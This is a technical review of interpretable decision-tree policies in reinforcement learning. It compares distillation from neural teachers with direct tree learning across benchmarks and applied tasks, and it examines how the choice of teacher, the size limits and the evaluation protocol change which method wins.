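The first distilled tree for HalfCheetah, by Bastani and colleagues, had 9,757 nodes, 4,879 of them leaves. It returned 4,014, or 96 per cent of its PPO teacher's 4,189. They did not look for a smaller tree with the same return.

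Ringer and Tokic limited their trees to 1,024 leaves before pruning. These are their returns on six of ten tasks, with the number of features as Kohler and colleagues list it:

| Task | Features | Tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 8 | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
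| HalfCheetah | 17 | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The trees nearly match their teachers on the small tasks, apart from LunarLander, where the teacher was weak. The tree keeps only 56 per cent of the teacher's return on HalfCheetah and 46 per cent on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably explains the loss. The large spread in return on Walker2d suggests that the robot walks well in some episodes and falls early in others.

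How good the HalfCheetah tree looks depends heavily on the teacher it is compared with. Ringer and Tokic's tree has about a fifth as many leaves as Bastani and colleagues' tree and its return is about 1,000 higher, but it copies a much stronger teacher. Measured against Bastani and colleagues' teacher, it would score 120 per cent. A better teacher probably also has a more complicated policy, so the tree size needed to match the teacher can rise simply because neural agents improve.

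The threshold for success also varies. Ringer and Tokic count Walker2d as solved at 1,500, which their tree reaches, but the same tree would fail the 2,000 threshold used by Kohler and colleagues. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that they lowered some thresholds subjectively, especially for the robots. On Hopper, for example, they lowered the usual threshold of 3,800 to 2,000 because the available PPO agent reached only 2,200.

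INTERPRETER had different results on some of these robots. With trees limited to tens of leaves, it matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. Its success on HalfCheetah is hard to reconcile with Ringer and Tokic's 56 per cent. They used far more leaves, and both studies took a teacher from the same public collection, trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions.

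Ringer and Tokic write that they used INTERPRETER's procedure, but the version they describe learns only from states that the teacher generated. It omits DAgger's step of collecting the teacher's labels for states that the tree itself reaches. This omission may account for part of the gap, because Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger clearly outperformed plain imitation on the simulated robots. INTERPRETER's oblique tests may account for more of the gap.

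A tree is an awkward way to control a robot, even when the task has a simple solution. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear policies solved MuJoCo tasks. For HalfCheetah, a linear policy needs 102 weights (17 × 6) and six constants, and its torques change smoothly with the state. A tree with 1,024 leaves stores 6,144 torque values in its leaves alone, but it can produce at most 1,024 combinations of torques, and its torques jump from one combination to another. The number of leaves needed also varies widely between robots. In Cichocki's results, 12 leaves were enough to match the teacher on Swimmer, while about 1,000 still fell short on Hopper.

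### How far the large trees could shrink

Some of the 1,024 leaves are there only because the limit allowed them. MountainCar is an exception, since its tree never grew beyond 340 leaves even when Ringer and Tokic allowed 2,048. They tested three pruning methods. One lowers the maximum depth, another cuts branches in which nearly all the data have the same label, and the third, DACP, worked best on most tasks. DACP runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited and removes the least visited nodes in batches. If the return drops too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, so that a rarely visited but essential node can stay.

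DACP sets the lowest acceptable return for each new tree from the returns of the original tree and the latest accepted tree. In an invented example, the original tree returns 5,000, each round may lose at most 5 per cent of that (250), and the return must never fall below 4,000. If the latest tree returns 4,600, the next one needs at least 4,350. If the latest returns 4,100, the next needs at least 4,000 rather than 3,850, because the higher limit applies. The pseudocode in the appendix uses the lower limit instead, which would let the return fall below 4,000 over several rounds. It is unclear which rule produced the results.

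Ringer and Tokic report that most tasks have a point after which further pruning sharply lowers the return, but they print figures for only the six-leaf CartPole tree and the tree for LunarLander with continuous actions. On LunarLander, the tree's return as a share of the teacher's changed like this:

| Leaves | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% |
| 654 | 83% |
| 126 | 62% |
| 116 | 52% |
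| 32 | 78% |
| 29 | 70% |

This run has no clear drop-off point, and the standard deviations are large, up to 164 on an average return of about 138. DACP uses these noisy averages to decide whether to accept a cut, so a lucky set of episodes can lead it to accept a harmful one. The table supports the claim that most of the leaves are unnecessary, but it only roughly indicates the smallest useful size. For HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the pruning results appear only as plotted curves, and pruning starts from trees that had already lost about half of the teacher's return.

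### Why direct methods are missing from these comparisons

None of these studies compares a distilled tree with a tree of the same size trained directly on one of the games or robots, so their results measure distillation alone. Bastani and colleagues tested one direct method, but only on CartPole. It was a form of fitted Q iteration that repeatedly refits a tree policy using a neural estimate of Q-values. After 200,000 episodes its return was 104 out of 200, while VIPER reached 200 with two leaves. DTPO has since found near-optimal CartPole trees without a teacher, so the earlier method's low return is weak evidence about newer direct methods.

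Exact methods need a table of all states. SPOT, the stepwise successor to OMDT, handled problems with about 8,000 states. Twenty Pong features with only ten values each would give 10²⁰ combinations, and the Atari simulator provides no table of transition probabilities.

Exhaustive search doesn't need such a table, but there are too many trees to try. With five thresholds for each of Seaquest's 180 features, there are 900 candidate tests. A tree with three tests and 18 possible actions can take about 77 trillion forms. The search method in *In Search of Trees* also requires a deterministic simulator, but the Atari games in the INTERPRETER experiments repeat actions at random.

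DTPO learns from batches of simulated play, and larger trees need larger batches. Its default batch of 10,000 steps gives each leaf of a 16-leaf tree an average of 625 steps. Each leaf of a 1,024-leaf tree gets only about 10, which is too few to tell a slightly better action from a slightly worse one. Keeping the average at 625 would require 640,000 steps per batch, or 960 million over the usual 1,500 iterations, compared with the 20 million steps used to train INTERPRETER's Atari teachers.

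Continuous actions are also hard for methods that choose from a fixed list. Allowing only three torques for each of HalfCheetah's six motors gives 3⁶ = 729 actions, and DTPO had trouble on Pendulum with as few as four. Kaptein's DTPO-c doesn't need a list, but the evidence for it comes from Pendulum, which has one motor. Distillation avoids the search for good torques because the teacher has already found them and CART only has to predict them.

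Pong looks like the most practical environment for a direct comparison. INTERPRETER produced a useful tree with 8 leaves there, a size within DTPO's normal range. DTPO could also use the same pairwise differences as additional features.

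## Applied problems: driving, buildings, networks and robot teams

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced ICCT, the directly trained tree with a linear formula in each leaf, and compared it with distilled trees and neural networks on the same simulated driving tasks. Most other applied work uses only distillation.

### How ICCT trains linear leaves

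A leaf in an ICCT tree computes the action from a few features. In the LunarLander tree that Paleja and colleagues print, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. At every training step, the tree chooses an action as follows:

1. As in SYMPOL, each test uses only its most heavily weighted feature and sends the state down one branch.
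2. The leaf stores a selection weight for every feature. Its formula uses only the e features with the largest selection weights, where the researchers fix e in advance.
3. The agent draws its action from a normal distribution around the formula's output, as in DTPO-c.

The straight-through estimator supplies gradients for the first two steps, and SAC trains all the parameters.

### Both routes on the driving tasks

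In lane keeping, the policy steers a car along a curving lane. The other three driving tasks come from the traffic simulator Flow, where the policy controls one car among simulated human drivers and must keep traffic moving smoothly. On a single-lane ring it sets the car's acceleration, and on a multi-lane ring it also changes lanes. The third road is a figure of eight, where the cars' paths cross in the middle.

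DAgger trains the distilled trees to imitate the largest of three networks. The table gives mean returns and standard errors over five seeds, with leaf counts in brackets. The feature counts for the Flow tasks follow from the published parameter counts.

| Task | Features | Distilled, constant leaves | Direct, constant leaves | Direct, two features per leaf | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
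| Inverted Pendulum | 4 | 776.6 ± 54.2 (32) | 984.0 ± 10.4 (32) | 1,000 ± 0 (4) | 1,000 ± 0 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 184.7 ± 17.3 (32) | 192.4 ± 10.7 (32) | 258.4 ± 7.0 (8) | 298.5 ± 0.7 |
| Lane keeping | 12 | 395.2 ± 13.8 (16) | 374.2 ± 55.8 (16) | 458.5 ± 6.3 (16) | 478.2 ± 6.7 |
| Single-lane ring | 44 | 121.5 ± 0.01 (16) | 120.5 ± 0.5 (16) | 121.9 ± 0.5 (16) | 121.8 ± 0.3 |
| Multi-lane ring | 66 | 1,249.4 ± 3.4 (31) | 1,271.7 ± 4.1 (16) | 1,280.4 ± 7.3 (16) | 1,239.5 ± 4.2 |
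| Figure of eight | 28 | 1,113.8 ± 9.5 (16) | 1,003.8 ± 27.2 (16) | 1,088.6 ± 21.6 (16) | 1,104.3 ± 9.4 |

With constant leaves, direct learning and distillation each lead on three tasks. Direct learning is clearly ahead on Inverted Pendulum and on the multi-lane ring, where its tree is also about half the size. Distillation is clearly ahead on the figure of eight. The differences on LunarLander and lane keeping are within the standard errors. On the single-lane ring, every policy except the hardened soft trees scores about the same, between 120 and 124.

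On each of the Flow tasks, at least one tree with 16 constant leaves does about as well as the best network, despite the large number of features. Lane keeping is harder for such trees, perhaps because the steering angle has to vary smoothly and a tree with 16 constant leaves can output only 16 angles.

The distilled tree on the multi-lane ring does better than its teacher, which averages 1,012. The teacher's standard error of 141 suggests that some of its training runs went badly, so the tree may have been distilled from one of the better runs.

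Paleja and colleagues also fitted trees to the teacher's recorded actions without DAgger. On lane keeping, such a tree returned −359 with 256 leaves, while the DAgger tree returned 395 with 16. On LunarLander, the tree fitted without DAgger returned −286 with 256 leaves, and the DAgger tree returned 185 with 32. The extra leaves did not make up for the lack of training data from states that the tree itself reaches. This supports the suspicion that the distilled trees in Marton and colleagues' comparison did poorly more because of plain imitation than because of distillation itself.

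The paper's headline claim is that ICCT outperforms neural networks by up to 33 per cent with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33 per cent is the best ICCT tree's gain over the average of the three networks on the multi-lane ring, and one of those networks has only 221 parameters and returned 646. The gain over the best network is 3 per cent. That network has 3,266 parameters, about 12 times as many as the tree's 269. The larger ratios are for a network with 83,458 parameters.

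### Why leaf counts mislead when leaves are linear

Suppose the correct steering angle is −0.5 times the car's offset from the centre of the lane, and the offset ranges from −1 to 1. One linear leaf gives the exact angle everywhere, while a tree with constant leaves needs 50 of them to keep every error within 0.01. If the angle also depends on the car's heading, with the same coefficient and range, one linear leaf is still enough, but the constant leaves now have to cover a square, which takes 10,000 of them.

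*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Facebook engineers replaced a neural policy for choosing video quality with a single linear function, equivalent to a tree with one leaf and no tests. They did this because the boundaries between the network's choices were nearly straight.

Counting all the numbers in a tree gives a fairer comparison. For L leaves, k outputs and e features per leaf, Paleja and colleagues count

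3(L − 1) + (2e + 1)·k·L.

On LunarLander, which has two outputs, a tree with 8 linear leaves of two features each contains 21 + 80 = 101 numbers, while a tree with 32 constant leaves contains 93 + 64 = 157. The tree with linear leaves is therefore smaller by this measure too, and it gets a higher return. Linear leaves lose this size advantage when each one uses every feature. On the multi-lane ring, a 16-leaf tree of that kind has 2,189 numbers, compared with 77 for a tree with 16 constant leaves.

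The formula also slightly overstates ICCT's size because it includes three numbers per test, although a test on one feature needs only two, the feature and a threshold. Paleja and colleagues count two per test for the distilled trees, so an ICCT and a distilled tree of the same form can be counted as having 61 and 46 parameters.

On LunarLander, with 8 leaves, the return rises from 190 with one feature per leaf to 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight. Adding leaves while keeping two features in each raised the return only slightly. Much of ICCT's lead over the distilled trees may therefore come from its linear leaves. Distillation could also fit linear leaves to a teacher's actions, but the study compares direct learning and distillation on equal terms only with constant leaves.

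Trees with linear leaves can still be verified. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the time to check a tree grows in proportion to the number of tests times the number of features. Each leaf covers a box of states, and a linear formula reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of the box, so a program can bound the output leaf by leaf. An engineer could check, for example, that the car never accelerates hard when a person is within five metres. Such a check covers individual decisions but does not show what happens over a whole journey.

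### Thousands of leaves for a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) wanted guarantees about whole episodes. In their task, a team of drones on a 20 × 20 grid has 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. Each drone senses only its immediate surroundings and can send one of 128 messages to drones within a distance of 8. It can stay still or move in one of four directions.

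The teachers are neural networks trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. For each drone, CART fits a tree to 100,000 recorded decisions. Fidelity is the share of new states in which the tree chooses the same action as the network. With five drones, the results were:

| Maximum depth | Decision nodes per drone | Fidelity | Required properties that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 91.2% | – |
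| 12 | – | 95.4% | – |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% | 16 of 18 |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% | 16 of 18 |

Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the size of the tree and raised fidelity by 0.4 points. The choice of features had a much larger effect. At depth 15, fidelity was 78.2 per cent with the 14 raw inputs and 97.9 per cent with 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range.

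At depth 15, the trees have a 43.8 per cent probability of capturing all three targets, while the networks captured all three in 48.2 per cent of simulated episodes. The trees' figure comes from a mathematical model that estimates how neighbouring drones behave, so part of the gap may be due to the model. Farooq and Iqbal give no separate task score for depth 20.

Both figures are more useful for comparing trees with networks than for judging how well either does the task. Elsewhere, the paper gives the networks a success rate of 73.8 per cent. It also reports that the team met a requirement to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70 per cent, although there are only three targets and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

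With a fidelity of 97.9 per cent, each drone's tree still disagrees with its network about four times in a full episode of 200 steps. Most disagreements occur in crowded areas, where several drones exchange messages, but only 7 per cent occur when another drone is within two cells. The risk of a collision is almost the same for trees and networks (0.3 and 0.2 per cent). The theoretical upper bound on the difference in risk is the number of steps times the error rate, but this gives 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore used simulation to check that the trees' safety results also hold for the networks.

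These trees are meant for formal verification. A program translates them into input for PRISM, which computes the probability of events such as collisions. This took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. For human inspection, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone decisions, rather than reading all 1,800 tests.

When each drone's tree is fitted separately, it may depend on its teammates acting as well as the neural teachers. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with a version of VIPER for teams, tested on traffic signals at neighbouring intersections. The method weights each state by how much the whole team would lose from its worst joint action, averaged over the team's members. All the trees then learn from the same important states, although CART still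 fits them one by one.

Chen and colleagues reject direct training because they say it is unstable and reduces performance. They cite, among other work, Silva and colleagues' soft trees, which did lose return when hardened. ICCT's driving results suggest that this judgement does not hold for every direct method.

### About 20 leaves for video streaming

A video player downloads a film in segments of a few seconds and has to choose a quality for each. If it chooses too high a quality, playback stalls. Pensieve, a widely studied neural policy for this problem, chooses among six qualities. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) lists Pensieve's 25 inputs, which include the last eight measurements of network speed, the last eight download times and the amount of video in the buffer.

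In *Beyond Interpretability*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) distilled Pensieve with a DAgger-like procedure called ComTree, but replaced CART's greedy search with an exact one. The search minimises the share of wrong labels plus 0.0005 per leaf, so an extra leaf must correct at least 0.05 per cent of the records. To make the search feasible, they first removed features and thresholds that did not improve accuracy, which cut the number of candidate tests from about 700,000 to between 40 and 60.

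The best tree uses 4 features, and more than 95 per cent of the trees that are nearly as good have 19 to 21 leaves. Pitree, an earlier distillation method based on greedy search, produced a tree with 31 leaves and 14 features. Jia and colleagues say their trees have about a fifth of Pitree's nodes, which does not fit these leaf counts. They may be comparing their trees with Pitree's limit of 100 nodes.

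The score rewards video quality and subtracts penalties for stalls and for changes in quality. On four sets of recorded network conditions, the means were:

| Network data | ComTree | Pitree | Pensieve | RobustMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Oboe | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 2.16 |
| Puffer, October 2021 | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| Puffer, February 2022 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

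The trees perform at least as well as their teacher, Pensieve. Their large lead on the Puffer data is probably due to Pensieve performing poorly there, since its scores vary about four times as much as the trees' and must include some very bad sessions. RobustMPC, a hand-designed algorithm, comes close to the trees or beats them, so a good policy for this task may not need to be complicated.

Agreement with the teacher did not predict performance well here. The near-equivalent trees all match Pensieve on about 91 per cent of the records, yet their scores on the same network data differ by up to 0.12. The drone trees match their teachers far more often but still complete the task less often.

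The study also tested, on a small scale, whether 31 leaves are few enough to edit. Pitree's tree was too cautious on fast 5G connections, so Jia and colleagues removed a test and made the tree choose the highest quality more often, but its 5G score fell from 3.81 to 3.77. They then asked language models to pick the most readable of their own trees and adapt it to 5G. The adapted tree, which uses three features, scored 4.16, and the adapted versions of less readable trees scored lower. This suggests that simpler trees are easier to adapt, but the result may not carry over from language models to engineers.

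### Heating and home energy

The heat pump controller in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* uses even fewer inputs, just four: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. A DQN teacher chooses among five power levels, and its reward falls as discomfort and electricity cost rise.

The method distils the DQN into a soft tree one test at a time. It always splits the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the teacher's, keeps the earlier tests fixed, and hardens the tests after training. The trees can be deep on one side and shallow on the other. The experiment compares them with full trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Given enough tests, the uneven trees come closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size. The results appear only as plots of daily rewards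 over 14 days, with no number given for the remaining gap in reward, and two weeks is a short evaluation for a heating system.

Other building studies use trees differently. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) fits a CART tree to approximately optimal heating and cooling decisions, then checks the tree's decision paths and corrects those that fail. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) uses a tree to illustrate how a PPO agent charges and discharges a battery, and attributes the tree's depth to the agent's complex decisions. Depth alone is weak evidence of that complexity, because it can also change with a size limit or arbitrary choices between equally good actions.

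### Did the drones need thousands of leaves?

| Task | Features available | Leaves | Tree against network | Direct learner tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Flow traffic tasks | 28 to 66 | 16 | about equal or better | yes |
| Lane keeping | 12 | 16 | 395 against 478 | yes |
| Video streaming | 25 | about 20 | equal or better | no |
| Heat pump | 4 | up to 32 | close, shown only in plots | no |
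| Drone team | 50 | about 1,800 per drone | 43.8% against 48.2% | no |

Only the driving study tried both learning trees directly and distilling them from neural networks. A direct learner such as DTPO could plausibly have handled the streaming and heat pump problems too, since both have a simulator, five or six actions and trees of at most 32 leaves.

The number of features does not explain the difference in size, since the multi-lane ring has more features than the drone task. Coordination through messages may require a more complicated policy, but how Farooq and Iqbal chose the size also matters. They aimed for high fidelity and limited only the depth, so CART could keep adding leaves for tiny improvements. Between depths 15 and 20, about 2,400 extra leaves raised fidelity by 0.4 points, or 0.00017 points per leaf. The penalty in the streaming study requires each leaf to add about 300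 times as much. At depth 10, the drone trees already agreed with their networks as often as the streaming trees did with Pensieve, but Farooq and Iqbal report no task score for that depth, so the smallest adequate tree for the drones remains unknown.

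## How the choice of benchmark and protocol changes the winner

Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees may have thousands of leaves partly because the researchers limited only the depth. Choices like this can also decide whether direct learning or distillation wins. The best evidence comes from two studies of the same 13 problems. In 2023, Vos and Verwer compared VIPER with OMDT, which needs a complete model. In 2024, they compared VIPER with DTPO, which learns from a simulator.

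### The same problems with two direct methods

The 2023 results at depth 4 allow up to 16 leaves, the same number as in the 2024 study. At that depth, OMDT and VIPER tie on six problems or differ by less than the rounding. These are the other seven:

| Problem | OMDT, depth 4 | VIPER, depth 4 | DTPO, 16 leaves | VIPER, 16 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozenlake 8×8 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
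| Frozenlake 12×12 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| System administrator 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1,610 | 1,709 |
| System administrator 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1,678 | 1,727 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.64 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Xor | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 997 |

The 2023 returns are discounted and normalised, while the 2024 returns are undiscounted and in each problem's own units, so only the order within each pair of columns can be compared.

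The same approach, either direct learning or distillation, does better in both studies on four of the seven problems, though on the two system administrator problems the margins are small compared with the variation between runs. On both Frozenlake grids, direct learning does better in the first study and distillation in the second. The opposite happens on tic-tac-toe, where OMDT ran out of time.

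The studies differ in the direct learner, VIPER's teacher, the form of the size limit and the measure of return. On Frozenlake 12×12, the change of direct learner explains much of the reversal. OMDT used the environment's model to find a good tree, while DTPO had to reach the goal by chance.

VIPER's own score on that grid also rose, from 0.19 to 0.62, but the two studies score trees differently. Reaching the goal after n steps earns 0.99ⁿ in the 2023 study and 1 in the 2024 study, however long it takes. This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cautious tree reaches the goal 70 per cent of the time and needs 100 steps, while a bold tree reaches it 50 per cent of the time in 30 steps. The cautious tree wins by 0.70 to 0.50 without discounting but loses by 0.26 to 0.37 with it. Vos and Verwer trained with γ = 0.99 in both studies, so in 2024 they trained the trees for discounted return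 but scored them without discounting.

Discounting can't explain the whole rise. The 2023 score is a share of the optimal policy's return. A tree with a success rate of 0.62 would score only 0.19 if it took about 118 steps longer than the optimal policy (0.62 × 0.99¹¹⁸ ≈ 0.19), or even longer if the optimal policy sometimes fails. The 2023 plots show VIPER's player falling into holes, which suggests that the earlier tree failed more often. A lack of leaves doesn't explain the low score either, since VIPER scored 0.19 at both depth 3 and depth 4.

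That leaves the teacher and the form of the size limit. The 2023 teacher was the exact optimal policy, while the 2024 teacher was a DQN, which may have learned a route that is easier to copy with few leaves. Neither study distilled both teachers under the same size limit, which would test this.

On Xor, the size limit explains most of VIPER's improvement. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a normalised score of 0.34 means the tree chooses correctly in 67 per cent of states. In the 2023 study, where only the depth changed between these runs, VIPER's trees chose correctly in about 57 per cent of states at depth 2, 67 per cent at depth 3 and 95 per cent at depth 4. The 2024 return of 996.65 out of 1,000 corresponds to 99.8 per cent correct actions.

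The last few points may come from limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth. At depth 4, every path has at most four tests, and a bad greedy first split wastes one of them on every path. A tree with 16 leaves and no depth limit can add more tests where its early splits were bad.

### Tasks that favour one method

Xor is hard for greedy splitting, but it needs no planning. Kohler and colleagues found that test-by-test learning worked far better on a task that needs no planning than on their grid, so success on Xor is weak evidence that a direct method can handle control problems.

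A study that includes OMDT has to use small problems. These also help distillation methods such as VIPER, because value iteration can compute an optimal policy to use as the teacher. VIPER doesn't have an optimal teacher on most real tasks.

The easier version of 3D navigation in the 2024 study is a very different task from the original. In the original, each cell's chance of destroying the robot is a random number between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. The shortest route between opposite corners takes 12 moves, so a robot that follows one without regard to the risks has an average survival chance of 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000. The easier version divides every risk by five, which raises this chance to 0.9¹², or 28 per cent.

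DTPO learned the easier version of the task but VIPER's DQN teacher did not, so direct learning's 2024 win depends on both the easier task and the choice of teacher.

The choice of actions also matters. On Pendulum with two torques, VIPER beat DTPO by a wide margin. Marton and colleagues kept the continuous torques, which VIPER can't handle, and SYMPOL clearly beat plain imitation. These results don't contradict each other, because the two comparisons used different direct learners and different distillation methods as well as different actions.

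In the stock-ordering problem, the agent can order anything from 0 to 99 items, so a tree with 8 leaves can use at most 8 of the 100 actions. With a single test, VIPER still reached 0.98 of the optimum when given an exact teacher, and OMDT reached 0.99. One test is enough for a rule that orders a fixed amount when stock runs low and nothing otherwise.

The number of actions seems to matter more for learning from a simulator. In its first batch of 10,000 steps, DTPO tries each of the 100 order sizes only about 100 times, spread over all stock levels. DTPO's final return was 8,606, compared with 9,659 for VIPER. VIPER's lead is slightly less than twice the combined standard error, so it is only weak evidence that having many actions favours distillation.

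Easy tasks don't show which method is better. At depth 4, OMDT and VIPER both score at least 0.95 on 6 of the 13 problems. CartPole is also too easy, because four leaves are enough and several methods reach the maximum return of 500. A method that does badly on CartPole is more likely to have unstable training or a bad teacher than too few leaves.

Vos and Verwer chose their 2024 tasks because the features are informative, unlike the pixels of an image. Such features help all trees relative to neural networks, so results on these tasks are weak evidence about whether trees can replace networks elsewhere. Marton and colleagues, discussing their own tasks, expect trees to do better on gridworlds than on physical control problems. They also restricted the agent's view to 3 × 3 squares so that the trees would be easy to draw.

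Similar tasks can inflate a count of wins. Three of the 17 problems in the 2024 study are Frozenlake grids and three are system administrator networks. VIPER beats DTPO on 10 problems to 7, but its wins include all three Frozenlake grids. Counting Frozenlake once and excluding the system administrator networks makes the score 6 to 6. Five of OMDT's eight strict wins at depth 3 also come from these two families. Marton and colleagues left the MiniGrid tasks out of their detailed averages because those tasks were too similar.

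### How the teacher changes the result

The table compares SYMPOL with the better of the two distilled trees in Marton and colleagues' PPO and A2C experiments.

| Task | SYMPOL, PPO | Best copy, PPO | SYMPOL, A2C | Best copy, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 | 295 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −84 | −99 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | −85 | −348 |
| MountainCar | 94 | 97 | 58 | about 0 |
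| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −502 | −1,467 |

With PPO, distillation slightly outperforms SYMPOL on Acrobot and MountainCar, although Marton and colleagues don't count these differences as statistically significant. With A2C, SYMPOL leads on all five tasks. On MountainCar, the A2C network got zero return, so the trees distilled from it had no successful policy to copy. On CartPole, SYMPOL's lead over the distilled trees grew from 24 with PPO to 205 with A2C, although the PPO and A2C networks performed equally well.

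The weak DQN in the 2024 study by Vos and Verwer affects VIPER in a similar way. The DQN averaged only 306 on CartPole, possibly because its replay memory held just 10,000 steps. Once the network balances the pole for 500 steps at a time, this memory holds only 20 episodes and soon contains almost no examples of a falling pole. The network may then lose its ability to recover. Vos and Verwer did not test this explanation, and a larger memory might have changed VIPER's result.

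### Seeds, samples and tuning

VIPER's CartPole return of 367 ± 121 is a mean over three seeds. Two runs at 488 and one at 125 would give these figures. If so, a typical VIPER run nearly matched DTPO's mean of 494, and one failed run caused most of the gap. The paper doesn't list the separate runs, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The main comparison also gives a rough idea of how much DTPO gained on swing-up when Vos and Verwer highlighted the best of six seeds in their size experiment. With 16 leaves, VIPER averaged 444 ± 18 and DTPO 414 ± 52. With three seeds, these standard errors correspond to standard deviations of about 32 and 91. If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of six runs is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean:

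- VIPER: 444 + 1.27 × 32 ≈ 485
- DTPO: 414 + 1.27 × 91 ≈ 530

Switching between the mean and the maximum moves DTPO from 30 points behind to about 45 ahead, with no change to either method. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The right statistic depends on how someone will use the method. An engineer who can run it six times and test each tree should compare methods by their best tree. Running time then matters too. On CartPole, one could train about 12 DTPO trees in the time it took to train one VIPER tree.

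The number of test episodes also varies, from 1,000 in Vos and Verwer's study to 25 in Marton and colleagues' study. Those 25 come from five training runs of five episodes each, and they are not independent because a bad run affects all five of its episodes.

The two methods in the 2024 study used similar amounts of simulated experience. DTPO used 15 million steps, plus the batches for testing its trees. VIPER used 10 million steps for the teacher and about 4.7 million to extract the tree. For each candidate tree, VIPER ran 10 episodes to collect new data and 50 to test the tree, so about five sixths of the extraction steps went into choosing the best tree.

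The comparison with neural networks was less even, because PPO had only 10 million steps. In the experiment with different tree sizes, DTPO's budget rose to 25 million. Marton and colleagues trained every method for 1 million steps. With that budget, DTPO could complete only 100 of its usual 1,500 iterations, so it would probably do much worse.

Tuning can favour one side even when both get the same amount of experience. Vos and Verwer tried several learning rates and batch sizes while developing DTPO, but they list a single set of DQN settings for all problems and mention no similar trials for it. Marton and colleagues gave SYMPOL and the neural network 60 tuning trials each. However, they tuned the network for its own performance rather than for how well a small tree could copy it, and they tuned the distilled trees only by trying two depths.

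Marton and colleagues also tuned the discount factor, so on Pendulum SYMPOL trained with 0.999, the network with 0.99 and the soft tree with 0.9. A reward 100 steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value at 0.999 but almost none at 0.9. The methods therefore optimized different objectives in training, but the final comparison is still fair because it uses undiscounted returns for all of them.

In their CartPole reproduction, Kohler and colleagues tuned the direct methods more heavily than the imitation-trained trees, which used default settings. Imitation still won, and the result is more convincing because the extra tuning should have helped the direct methods.

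### Size limits and how trees are counted

The size limit affects how large a lead a study will find. Averaged over the 13 problems in the 2023 study, OMDT's lead over VIPER in normalised return was:

| Maximum depth | Mean lead of OMDT |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.07 |

Vos and Verwer report their main results for depth 3, where direct learning with OMDT has its largest average lead. They chose that depth because such trees are still easy to read, but a reader who sees only the main table gets the comparison most favourable to OMDT.

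Comparing methods at a single depth can be misleading. On Xor, OMDT's lead is 0.10 at depth 1, 0.87 at depth 2, 0.66 at depth 3 and 0.10 at depth 4. On the tree-shaped computer network, the lead is 0.14 at depth 3 and zero at depth 4.

Pruning can also change which tree looks smaller. SYMPOL's pruned trees average 50.5 nodes, compared with 60.3 for the depth-5 copies, which were apparently left unpruned. Removing one sixth of the copies' nodes would close the gap. SYMPOL's own pruning rules probably wouldn't remove that many, because CART never adds a test that leaves one side without data. Merging sibling leaves that have the same action might.

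### Which choices favour which route

| Choice | Favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model available | Direct learning with OMDT | Frozenlake 12×12 at depth 4: 0.81 against 0.19 |
| Simulator only, rare rewards | Distillation over DTPO | Frozenlake 12×12 with 16 leaves: 0.62 against 0.15 |
| Greedy trap with few leaves | Exact direct search | Xor at depth 2: 1.00 against 0.13 |
| Easier 3D navigation with a DQN teacher | Direct learning | 49 against 0, but a tie on the original with an exact teacher |
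| Pendulum with two torques | Distillation over DTPO | −207 against −628 |
| Pendulum with continuous torques | SYMPOL over plain imitation | −323 against −854 |
| More actions than leaves | Distillation over DTPO, weakly | Stock ordering: 9,659 against 8,606 |
| Easy tasks | Neither | Both at 0.95 or more on 6 of 13 problems at depth 4 |
| Informative features | Trees over networks | Basis on which the 2024 tasks were chosen |
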